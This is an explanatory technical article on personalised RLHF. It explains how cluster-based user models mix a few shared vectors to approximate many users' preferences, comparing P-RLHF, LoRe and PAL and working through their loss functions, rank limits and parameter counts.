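# Cluster-based user models in personalised RLHF: approximating many users' preferences with a few shared vectors

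## Reward learning from human feedback and why one reward does not fit everyone

A cluster-based user model adapts one language model to many people by learning a small set of vectors that all users share. Each user also has a few weights, which set how much of each shared vector goes into that user's own vector. This personal vector then steers the language model's replies. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, alongside another that stores a separate full-size vector for every user. The cluster-based design needs less storage, but it assumes that people's preferences overlap enough for a handful of vectors, mixed in different proportions, to approximate those of thousands of users.

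Both designs amend the usual method of training language models on human judgements, which makes no provision for individual users at all.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between replies, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write down what makes a reply good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and asked hired labellers which of two summaries of the same post was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer, which lets it output a single score for a post and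 its summary. Finally, they had the language model write summaries, scored them with the reward model, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects rewards to choices. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two replies, and r for the reward. Then the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

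$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which comes to minimising the average of −log σ(reward of the chosen reply − reward of the rejected one).

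Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about the reinforcement-learning step. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, the best possible language model for a reward r is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

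Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute in practice. But the equation also runs backwards: the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the gap between two replies. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

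with y_w the chosen reply and y_l the rejected one. One ordinary training run on the comparisons replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler code and more stable training. DPO still assumes Bradley-Terry, though, and still fits a reward, only an implicit one. Any trouble with having a single reward carries over to it.

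### What a single reward does with disagreement

The formula has no variable for the person choosing. Datasets often record who made each comparison, but standard training ignores this information. Li and colleagues call the resulting assumption preference uniformity: for every user u, P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). They grant that this may be reasonable for factuality or safety. It is wrong for matters of style, and they prove two lemmas about the consequences.

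Suppose 100 people compare the same long reply and short reply. Seventy always prefer the long one and thirty always prefer the short one. Let s be the long reply's reward minus the short reply's. The average loss is −0.7 log σ(s) − 0.3 log σ(−s). Its slope is σ(s) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(s) = 0.7, or s ≈ 0.85. In general, the fitted probability that one reply in a pair is preferred equals its share of the votes (Li and colleagues' first lemma).

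The majority's true probability of choosing the long reply is 1, so the pooled figure of 0.7 is off by 0.3. For the minority, whose true probability is 0, it is off by 0.7. The second lemma covers groups that don't always choose the same reply. The minority's error is the majority's share of users times the distance between the two groups' true probabilities, and the majority's error is the minority's share times the same distance. If a 70% majority picks the long reply 90% of the time and the minority picks it 20% of the time, the pooled figure is 69%, which misses the minority by 49 points and the majority by 21. If the majority's share rises to 90%, the minority's error grows to 63 points, so the reward fits the smaller group even worse as its share shrinks.

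Li and colleagues describe this as majority voting, which is slightly too strong for the reward itself, because the reward accurately records the pool's 70/30 split. The winner-take-all effect appears later, when the language model is trained to maximise the reward. If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, the formula for the best model puts the odds of the long reply at 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the model still writes the short reply 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, it does so about 16% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 4,800 to 1, so with a penalty this weak, the thirty people who wanted short replies almost never see one.

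The voting picture also needs a correction when a prompt has more than two possible replies, because one set of rewards must then fit all the pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with plentiful data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks replies by Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B gets the highest reward because it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60%. A minority can therefore change which reply gets the highest reward, but whether it does depends on which other replies happen to be available.

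Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but deprives a few of information they badly need. The user's income is an example of "hidden context", the researchers' term for information that affects the feedback but that the reward model never receives as an input.

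The lemmas concern votes on identical pairs, but most real pairs get only one vote. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Applied literally, the lemmas would imply an infinite reward gap for a pair with one vote. But a neural network gives similar rewards to similar texts, so it in effect pools different people's votes on similar comparisons. The reward therefore depends on the majority across some neighbourhood of prompts, and nobody chooses that neighbourhood's boundaries.

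Later work describes the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an even split, in which one user likes formal replies, another likes casual ones, and the shared reward scores both styles about equally, satisfying neither user. *PAFO* (2026) treats a reward model trained on mixed data as the majority group's model. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the standard procedure is still to fit one model to everyone and treat differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking.

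Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide some direct evidence of how much people's preferences differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they had 1,500 people rate replies from 21 language models. In their US sample, even the model people picked most often was the first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among four. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but far from agreement. Some of this spread surely comes from models being good at different topics, so the figure doesn't measure differences in taste alone.

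### Between one reward and one model per user

One remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this for agents that learn behaviour from comparisons of recorded trajectories, using the Bradley-Terry loss to fit each user's model to that user's comparisons alone. Conflicting users then no longer interfere with each other, but users with similar preferences can't benefit from each other's data either, and each network has to be trained on one person's comparisons, of which there may be only twenty. A milder version fits one reward model per group of annotators. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a self-described preliminary study, reports that this improves alignment with each group but leaves open whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

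Li and colleagues keep a single base language model and attach a small user model that turns a user's identity into a user embedding, the vector or stack of vectors that represents that person. An individual user model stores a full-size embedding for each person, while a cluster-based user model stores K shared vectors, called cluster centres, and gives each person K weights on them. With one centre and the same weight for everyone, the cluster-based model reduces to a single reward for all, and with as many independent centres as users, it can reproduce any table of individual embeddings. The interesting case is when K is far below the number of users, where the model can be accurate only if people's preferences vary along a few shared dimensions.

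Two standard methods connect such embeddings to a language model. A soft prompt is a short run of learned vectors that the system places in front of the text. The base model processes them like the vectors of ordinary words, though they correspond to no words. In Li and colleagues' system, the user embedding is a soft prompt. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter changes the network itself. Training leaves a large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the number of trained parameters small.

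### The precedent in crowdsourcing

Personalised RLHF took the idea of describing many people by a few shared profiles from research on crowdsourcing, where companies pay many online workers to label data and must handle their mistakes. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 model gives every worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often that worker gives each answer for each true answer. It estimates the tables and the true answers together. But in an open marketplace, a few workers label a lot and most label very little, so most of the tables are estimated from almost no data.

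Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, allowed only a limited number of distinct confusion matrices and assigned each worker to one of them, so that all the labels from a cluster help estimate the same matrix. (They credit clustering workers to Venanzi and colleagues and to Moreno and colleagues, both in 2015.) They tested the model on 100 simulated workers and 1,000 yes-or-no tasks. With two or ten labels per worker, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene model fell almost to chance, while the clustered model stayed accurate. With 100 labels per worker, both were accurate, even when nearly half the workers were adversarial. The setup favoured the clustered model, since the simulated workers came in exactly two kinds, honest and adversarial. Still, the test shows that sharing can help when each person contributes little data, and that the gain shrinks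 as individual data accumulate.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on the work of Imamura and colleagues, but they changed two things. Imamura and colleagues put each worker in a single cluster, whereas the user weights allow mixtures. The purpose also changed from removing workers' peculiarities, which are errors in a labelling task with a true answer, to learning users' peculiarities, which have no true answer to be checked against.

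### Three datasets

Most experiments on cluster-based models and their alternatives use a few datasets of comparisons, and how each dataset was collected limits what researchers can learn from it about individuals.

Reddit TL;DR, the summarisation dataset from Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 comparisons labelled with the identity of the person who made them. The busiest labellers made thousands of comparisons each, which is ideal for fitting a model per person, but the project worked hard to remove personal taste. The researchers trained labellers to judge as they themselves did, gave them a ranked list of criteria and dismissed the poorest performers. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves, and Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to hard and subjective comparisons. When Li and colleagues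 used the data, they kept the posts, summaries and worker identities but replaced the real choices with simulated ones.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to capture disagreement. Participants from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations on subjects they chose, many of them deliberately controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies per turn. Because participants chose their own subjects, each prompt has a single annotator. Two participants may therefore favour different models because they asked about different things, a confound that Kirk and colleagues discuss. Each participant also made few comparisons, with a median of 19.

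Community Alignment addresses both weaknesses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected it from paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. They also changed how the candidate replies were generated. When they drew four replies independently from one model, the set included one that leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. A user model, whether shared or individual, cannot learn who prefers religious replies to secular ones if no comparison includes both.

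| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR, 10 busiest workers | 10 | 23,299 | 2,330 (mean) |
| Reddit TL;DR, 40 busiest workers | 40 | 38,065 | 952 (mean) |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) |

The TL;DR rows show the training data that Li and colleagues kept after filtering, and the other two rows use Zhang and colleagues' count. In TL;DR, the ten busiest workers made 61% of the forty workers' comparisons. This imbalance led Imamura and colleagues to pool workers.

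## How a cluster-based user model is built and trained

In Li and colleagues' P-RLHF (personalised RLHF) framework, the user model takes an identifier for each person and, optionally, a text about them, such as survey answers or a self-description. The identifier is a number from 1 to m for a known user and 0 for any unknown user.

P-RLHF represents the text with the base model's word vectors, unchanged. A user's identifier, such as the number 412, contains no information about the user, so training has to learn an embedding for it from that person's comparisons. The embedding is a stack of T_u vectors with d coordinates each, where d is the length of the base model's word vectors. Li and colleagues usually set T_u to 10.

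### Uniform, individual and cluster-based embeddings

The simplest user model gives every identifier the same embedding, which may even be empty. This is standard RLHF, with one reward for everyone.

The individual user model stores a generic embedding e₀ and, for each user i, a personal offset oᵢ of the same size:

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i.$$

Every user's comparisons help train e₀, so it can capture what users have in common. Each offset then only has to represent how one user differs. An unknown user has no offset, so the model uses e₀ alone.

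In the cluster-based user model, the K centres, v₁ to v_K, are each as large as a full embedding, and a user's embedding is their weighted sum:

$$e_i = w_{i1}v_1 + w_{i2}v_2 + \dots + w_{iK}v_K.$$

The formula also covers index 0, so the generic embedding is also a mixture of the centres, with its own weights. Unlike the individual model, this model has no separate common part, so it has to represent what all users share through the centres, using weights that the system fits to each user separately. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds a common part to a related model of rewards by splitting each user's weights into a population vector and a personal deviation. It fits the population vector to the preferences users share and each deviation to that user's comparisons alone.

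### The table of embeddings as a product

Write the T_u vectors of an embedding end to end, so that each user has a single row of T_u × d numbers. Let E be the table of all these rows, W the table of user weights and V the table of cluster centres. Then

$$\underbrace{E}_{(m+1)\times T_u d} \;=\; \underbrace{W}_{(m+1)\times K}\;\underbrace{V}_{K\times T_u d}.$$

Every row of E is a linear combination of the K rows of V, so the rank of E is at most K, however many users there are. It can be lower, for instance if one centre is a multiple of another.

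Li and colleagues describe this product as a low-rank approximation of the table that an individual user model would store. Their training fits W and V directly to the comparisons, without first computing that table and compressing it, and the base model changes at the same time. The result may therefore not be the closest rank-K table to the one that individual training would have produced.

In a small example, six users have embeddings with three coordinates, and there are two centres, v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2, 1). The table shows the embeddings first under hard clustering, where each user has one weight of 1 and the rest 0 ("one-hot" weights), and then under mixed weights.

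| User | One-hot weights | Embedding | Mixed weights | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| 6 | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2, 0) |

With one-hot weights, the six users share two embeddings and the system treats users 1, 2 and 3 identically. With mixed weights, all six embeddings differ, yet the table still has rank 2. The third coordinate is always half the sum of the first two, because that holds for both centres and adding or scaling vectors preserves it. A user whose ideal embedding was (0, 0, 1) would break the pattern. The closest the model can get is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), with a weight of ⅙ on each centre. (At this size the factorisation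 saves nothing, since 12 weights and 6 centre coordinates make 18 numbers, as many as the full table holds. The saving comes with longer vectors and more users.)

The name "cluster-based" is accurate only for one-hot columns, where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In P-RLHF the weights can be any real numbers, and training doesn't push them towards 0 or 1. K is therefore the number of directions along which embeddings can vary, not the number of types of people the model has found.

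An individual centre also has no fixed meaning. If we replace the two centres above with (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and make each user's new weights the sum and the difference of their old ones, in that order, every embedding stays the same. User 6, for example, now has weights (0, 2). Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that, for any invertible K × K matrix R, the weights WR⁻¹ and the centres RV give the same product as W and V. Anyone who inspects a centre to learn what "type 3" users like is therefore looking at one arbitrary choice among infinitely many. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* avoids the problem by interpreting only the combined directions, which this change does not affect.

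### Training with P-DPO

For a comparison by user i, the system multiplies the user's weights by the table of centres to produce T_u vectors. The base model receives these as a soft prompt, together with the vectors of any user text, and computes the probability of each of the two replies. Li and colleagues train the base model's LoRA adapter and the user model together, so the base model learns to respond to the T_u vectors while they are still changing.

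Their loss, P-DPO, is DPO computed twice for each comparison. Let t be the user's text, if there is one, and define the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen reply y_w and the rejected reply y_l under an embedding e:

$$\Delta(e) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, t, e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, t, e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The loss for the comparison is then

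$$-\,\alpha\,\log\sigma\big(\Delta(e_i)\big)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\log\sigma\big(\Delta(e_0)\big),$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set in advance. The reference model receives neither the text nor the embedding, so all users share one starting point.

The user-specific term, weighted by α, trains the model to predict this choice given the identifier of the user who made it. The user-agnostic term uses the same comparison but sets the identifier to 0, which trains the model to predict everyone's choices from the generic embedding, much as ordinary DPO would. With the earlier 70/30 split over length, the user-specific term can fit both groups' choices if their embeddings differ. The user-agnostic term cannot separate the groups, so it pulls the generic prediction towards 70% for the long reply. Both terms include the user's text where it is available, so the generic prediction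 lacks only the identifier.

At α = 0, only the generic embedding is trained, and training captures nothing about individual users. At α = 1, each comparison still trains e₀ in an individual user model, because e₀ is part of every user's embedding. In a cluster-based model, however, the weights for index 0 appear only in the user-agnostic term, which drops out at α = 1. These weights would keep their initial values while the cluster centres changed, so a new user would get an essentially arbitrary mixture of centres. Li and colleagues use α = 0.5 in most of their experiments.

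Differentiating the loss shows how users share what they contribute. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to user i's embedding, which points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ik}} = g_i\cdot v_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \sum_i w_{ik}\,g_i.$$

Training on a comparison by user i changes that user's weights according to how much each centre would have helped predict the comparison. It also moves each centre in proportion to the user's weight on it, which changes the embeddings of everyone else who uses that centre. If weights are one-hot, this affects only users in the same cluster, but if they are mixed, it affects nearly all users. This helps when users have tastes in common and does harm when a few users who supply many comparisons move a centre towards tastes that others don't share.

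P-DPO averages over comparisons, so users who contribute more of them have more influence. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) averages within each user first, so a person with 2,000 comparisons counts as much as one with 20. This difference matters for a dataset like TL;DR, where some users contributed far more comparisons than others.

The product structure also makes training harder. With the centres fixed, finding a user's weights in a linear reward model is ordinary logistic regression, which has no misleading local optima. Learning weights and centres together removes that guarantee. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results then varied widely with the random starting point, so they start from a singular value decomposition (a standard way of finding the best low-rank approximation to a table) of the recorded choices, with one row per user and one column per pair of replies.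 They also penalise large user weights. Doubling the weights and halving the reward functions changes no prediction, so without a penalty either can grow very large. The starting point depends on users having judged the same pairs. In PRISM's raw comparisons, each prompt has one annotator, so the users' rows don't overlap and the decomposition can't detect where users agree or disagree.

### Combining reward functions instead of prompts

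Li and colleagues also describe a version for ordinary reward models. The extra layer of a reward model is a single learned vector, the linear head, and the score is its inner product with h(x, y), the vector that the rest of the network computes for the prompt and reply. If T_u = 1, the user embedding can serve as that head. Substituting the cluster-based formula gives

$$r_i(x,y) = e_i\cdot h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\big(v_k\cdot h(x,y)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

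Each centre is now a reward function φ_k shared by all users, and a user's personal reward is a weighted sum of the K functions. Training uses the same two-part loss, with rewards in place of the log-ratios. A reward model only scores text, so the system also needs a language model to write personalised replies. It can sample several replies from the language model and keep the one with the highest personal reward, or train the language model to increase that reward.

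LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) starts from this formula, which Bose and colleagues take from collaborative ranking, a technique for recommending products or films from partial data. The data can be pictured as a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible item, where each entry is that user's reward for the item. If tastes overlap, a low-rank product can fill in the missing entries. With language models, an item is any prompt together with any reply. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 allow 32,000²⁰⁴⁸ texts, too many to store a column for each, so LoRe computes the columns instead. In the experiments, a frozen reward model supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each prompt and reply, and a learned matrix turns it into K scores. Each user has K weights, which must be non-negative and add up to one.

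*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly learns a set of shared scores, called reward features, and only a few parameters for each person. It interprets each feature as a criterion that people use to judge replies, and notes that raters never have to put their criteria into words. When the user weights are free, the problem of interchangeable centres affects this interpretation, because the features together may cover people's criteria without any single feature matching a criterion.

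*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls its shared vectors prototypes and offers two versions. PAL-A gives each user an "ideal point", a location in the space of replies, and ranks replies by their distance from it, closest first. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points. A learned function f, usually a small neural network, maps both the reply and the ideal point into a new space before PAL-A measures the distance between them. PAL-B replaces the fixed ideal point with one that depends on the prompt. It has K functions that each turn the prompt into a vector, averages these vectors using the user's weights, and takes the inner product of that average and the reply's vector. In both versions, the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

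Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, since its reward is linear in the user weights. PAL-A is linear too, in effect, when f is. If f multiplies by a matrix A, and a is the user's ideal point, the score is

$$-\lVert Ah - Aa\rVert^2 = -\lVert Ah\rVert^2 + 2\,(Ah)\cdot(Aa) - \lVert Aa\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every reply, so it cancels when two replies are compared. The first is the same for every user, so it acts as a shared direction. Only the middle term makes comparisons differ between users, and it is linear in the weights because a is linear in them. When f is a neural network, f(a) is no longer a weighted average of the mapped prototypes. The rank of PAL-A's rewards then depends on the number of coordinates in the mapped space, which may be far larger than K. Bose and colleagues used 512 coordinates when they ran PAL for comparison.

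| Model | What users mix | User weights | Reward linear in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, soft prompt | K prompts | any real numbers | no |
| Li and colleagues, linear head | K heads | any real numbers | yes |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | K reward functions | any real numbers | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, PAL-A | K ideal points | non-negative, sum to one | only if f is linear |
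| Chen and colleagues, PAL-B | K functions of the prompt | non-negative, sum to one | yes |
| Bose and colleagues, LoRe | K reward functions | non-negative, sum to one | yes |

Later papers sometimes omit the distinctions in the third column. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes both LoRe and Shenfeld and colleagues as using weights that sum to one, but Shenfeld and colleagues define theirs as arbitrary real numbers.

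### Signed and non-negative weights

Suppose one user always wants longer summaries and another always wants shorter ones. Let φ(x, y) be a reward that increases with the length of the summary y. If weights can be negative, one centre is enough to represent both users. The first user has weight +1 and reward φ, and the second has weight −1 and reward −φ, so the difference in reward between any two summaries has opposite signs for the two users.

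With one centre, φ, and non-negative weights, two users can't have opposite preferences. If their weights are a and b, their reward gaps for any pair of replies are a and b times the same number, so the gaps can't have opposite signs. If each user's weights must also sum to one, both users have weight 1 and therefore the same reward. Adding a second centre, −φ, allows opposite preferences. A user with weight w on φ and 1 − w on −φ has the reward (2w − 1)φ, which runs from −φ at w = 0, through indifference at w = ½, to φ at w = 1. The table of rewards still has rank 1, because the second centre is the first with its sign reversed. The number of centres can therefore exceed the rank, so the same K doesn't mean the same thing in LoRe as in a model with free weights.

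The difference is smaller than it may look. Think of each user's K signed weights as a point in K-dimensional space. Any finite set of points on a line fits between two endpoints, any finite set in a plane fits inside a large enough triangle, and in general K + 1 corners can enclose any finite set in K dimensions. Taking the corners as new centres turns every user's weights into non-negative ones that sum to one. Anything a signed model with K centres can express, a non-negative one can therefore express with K + 1, as long as its reward functions can be arbitrarily large, as LoRe's can. (PAL-B fixes the length of its vectors, so there the argument doesn't go through exactly.)

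The constraint matters more once training has fixed the centres. In the six-user example, LoRe and PAL allow only mixtures on the line segment between v₁ and v₂, where users 1 to 4 lie. User 6, at (2, −2, 0), is beyond one end, so the nearest allowed embedding is v₁. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new users' tastes may fall outside the region that the prototypes enclose.

User 5 is off the segment for a different reason. Its embedding, (2, 2, 2), is twice user 3's, (1, 1, 1), so when used as a linear head it ranks replies the same way but doubles every reward gap. For a pair where user 3 picks the better reply 73% of the time, user 5 picks it 88% of the time. Free weights can represent this difference in consistency between people with the same taste. Weights that sum to one can do so only with suitable centres, such as a set that includes an opposed pair that partly cancels.

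In return, the constrained weights are easier to read, as shares of a few styles, and they can't grow without limit. The limit matters with small samples. If someone has made five comparisons and always chosen the longer reply, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the weight on length grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Unconstrained weights need a penalty to prevent this, which brings back some of the bias that the constraint would have introduced.

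### What K limits in a soft prompt

With a linear reward head, the table of every user's reward for every reply also has this product structure. It equals W times the K rows of φ values, so its rank is at most K. The same limit applies to the gaps between rewards, but not to the probabilities of choosing, because σ is nonlinear. Suppose one user has reward gaps of 1 and 2 on two pairs of replies, and another has gaps of 2 and 4. The table of gaps has rank 1. The probabilities are 73% and 88% for the first user and 88% and 98% for the second. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the table of probabilities has rank 2.

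A soft prompt passes through every layer of the base model before it affects a reply, so the implicit reward, β log(π(y | x, eᵢ)/π_ref(y | x)), is a nonlinear function of the embedding. Doubling the embedding doesn't double the reward, and reversing its sign doesn't reverse the preference. K still caps the rank of the embedding table, but not that of the reward table.

Suppose three users prefer short, medium and long replies respectively. With one centre in a linear head, every user's rewards are a multiple of the same φ, so each user's favourite must be the reply with either the highest or the lowest φ, and the model can satisfy at most two of the three. With one centre in a soft prompt, the users could have weights −1, 0 and 1, which give three different embeddings. Training could teach the base model to write briefly after −v, at medium length after the zero vector and at length after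 v. More generally, any m users with different weights on one centre have m different embeddings, and a flexible enough network could map these to any m rewards for each reply. A single centre could therefore, in principle, serve any number of users with unrelated tastes. In practice, more centres should still help because real networks tend to respond similarly to similar embeddings, but the construction doesn't guarantee any particular relation between K and the variety of preferences.

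High-rank embeddings can also produce simple preferences. In Li and colleagues' simulation, each worker prefers either longer or shorter summaries, so a single reward function, weighted positively for some workers and negatively for others, could represent them all. An individual user model gives ten such workers ten separate embeddings, which may well be linearly independent, and the base model has to learn that they correspond to only two kinds of behaviour. The argument that one centre can serve users with opposite preferences through positive and negative weights also applies directly only to a linear head. That may be part of why Li and colleagues got better accuracy with five centres than with two, though their users were of only two kinds.

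Removing the reward model doesn't by itself break the link between K and preferences. Bose and colleagues describe a version of LoRe that fine-tunes K separate language models with a DPO-style loss and sums their log-ratios, weighted by the user's K numbers. This makes the implicit reward linear in the weights again and restores the cap on its rank, but it requires K fine-tuned models instead of one. In P-RLHF, adding a personal text about each user loosens the cap further, because two people with identical weights but different self-descriptions give the base model different inputs. K then limits only what the system learns from their identifiers.

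## Counting parameters against the base model

With one generic embedding and m offsets, each a stack of T_u vectors with d coordinates, the individual user model has

$$(m+1)\times T_u\times d$$

parameters. The cluster-based model has K centres of the same size and m + 1 sets of K weights:

$$K\times T_u\times d \;+\; (m+1)\times K.$$

Both counts grow linearly with the number of users, but each new user adds T_u × d numbers to the first and only K to the second, as long as K stays fixed. Hard clustering needs even less per user, since it only records which centre each person belongs to.

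Clustering doesn't save storage for every K. Write n for m + 1 and D for T_u × d. The second count is smaller than the first when

$$K < \frac{nD}{n+D}.$$

This limit is lower than both n and D, so a model with enough centres to reproduce any table of embeddings has more parameters than the table. In the six-user example, which left out index 0, the limit is 18/9 = 2, so using two centres saved nothing.

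The limit on K would be higher if the system removed some redundancy. Multiplying the weights by an invertible K × K matrix and the centres by its inverse leaves every embedding unchanged, so in general K² of the stored numbers are redundant. Without them, the cluster-based count is smaller than the full table by (n − K)(D − K), which is positive whenever K is below both n and D. At K = 10, removing them would save only 100 numbers, which is hardly worth doing.

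### From 1,500 users to a million

For PRISM, Li and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the base model. Its word vectors have 4,096 coordinates, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Li and colleagues give T_u = 10 for their other two datasets but no value for PRISM. If they also used 10 for PRISM, each embedding has 40,960 numbers, and the counts are as follows.

| Users | Individual | Cluster-based, K = 10 | Cluster-based, K = 100 | Largest K that saves storage |
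|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 61.5 million | 0.42 million | 4.2 million | 1,447 |
| 1,000,000 | 41.0 billion | 10.4 million | 104 million | 39,348 |

With ten centres, the cluster-based model is 145 times smaller than the individual one at 1,500 users and about 3,900 times smaller at a million. The ratio approaches D/K, here 4,096, as more users join. At 1,500 users, 96% of the cluster-based model's parameters are in the centres, while at a million users, 96% are user weights. The two parts are the same size at about 41,000 users.

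Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layer sizes as Llama 3 8B, has 8.03 billion parameters according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). At 40,960 parameters per user, the individual table becomes as large as the base model at about 196,000 users. A cluster-based model reaches that size at about 80 million users with K = 100 and about 800 million with K = 10.

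Clustering therefore saves a lot of memory for a service with millions of users, but very little for PRISM. At two bytes per number, a table of separate embeddings for 1,500 people takes 123 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. Using ten cluster centres instead at that scale needs a different justification, such as better predictions from the few comparisons each person made.

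These counts depend on T_u. When the embedding serves as the linear head of a reward model, T_u is 1, so the individual table is a tenth as large and matches the base model's parameter count only at about 1.96 million users.

### The claim that the user model is lightweight

Li and colleagues call their user model "lightweight" because it has far fewer trainable parameters than the language model. For example, they say that with K = 10 on PRISM it has far fewer than a tenth as many. That user model has about 425,000 parameters if T_u is 10. It is less clear which of the language model's parameters to count, because they trained a LoRA adapter of rank 8 and left the base model's weights fixed.

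At rank 8, adapting a weight matrix with *a* inputs and *b* outputs takes two thin matrices with 8(*a* + *b*) parameters in total. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and three feed-forward matrices. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. The key and value matrices have only 1,024 outputs, because the 32 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. The feed-forward matrices map between 4,096 and 14,336 dimensions. The adapter's size therefore depends on which of the seven matrices it covers.

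| What training changes | Parameters per layer | Total | User model (K = 10) relative to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on query and value | 106,496 | 3.4 million | 12.5% |
| Adapter on all four attention matrices | 212,992 | 6.8 million | 6.2% |
| Adapter on all seven matrices | 655,360 | 21.0 million | 2.0% |
| Every weight in the base model | n/a | 8.03 billion | 0.005% |

The claim is true if the adapter covers all seven matrices, in which case the user model is about a fifth of the claimed maximum size. If the adapter covers only the query and value matrices, the claim is false.

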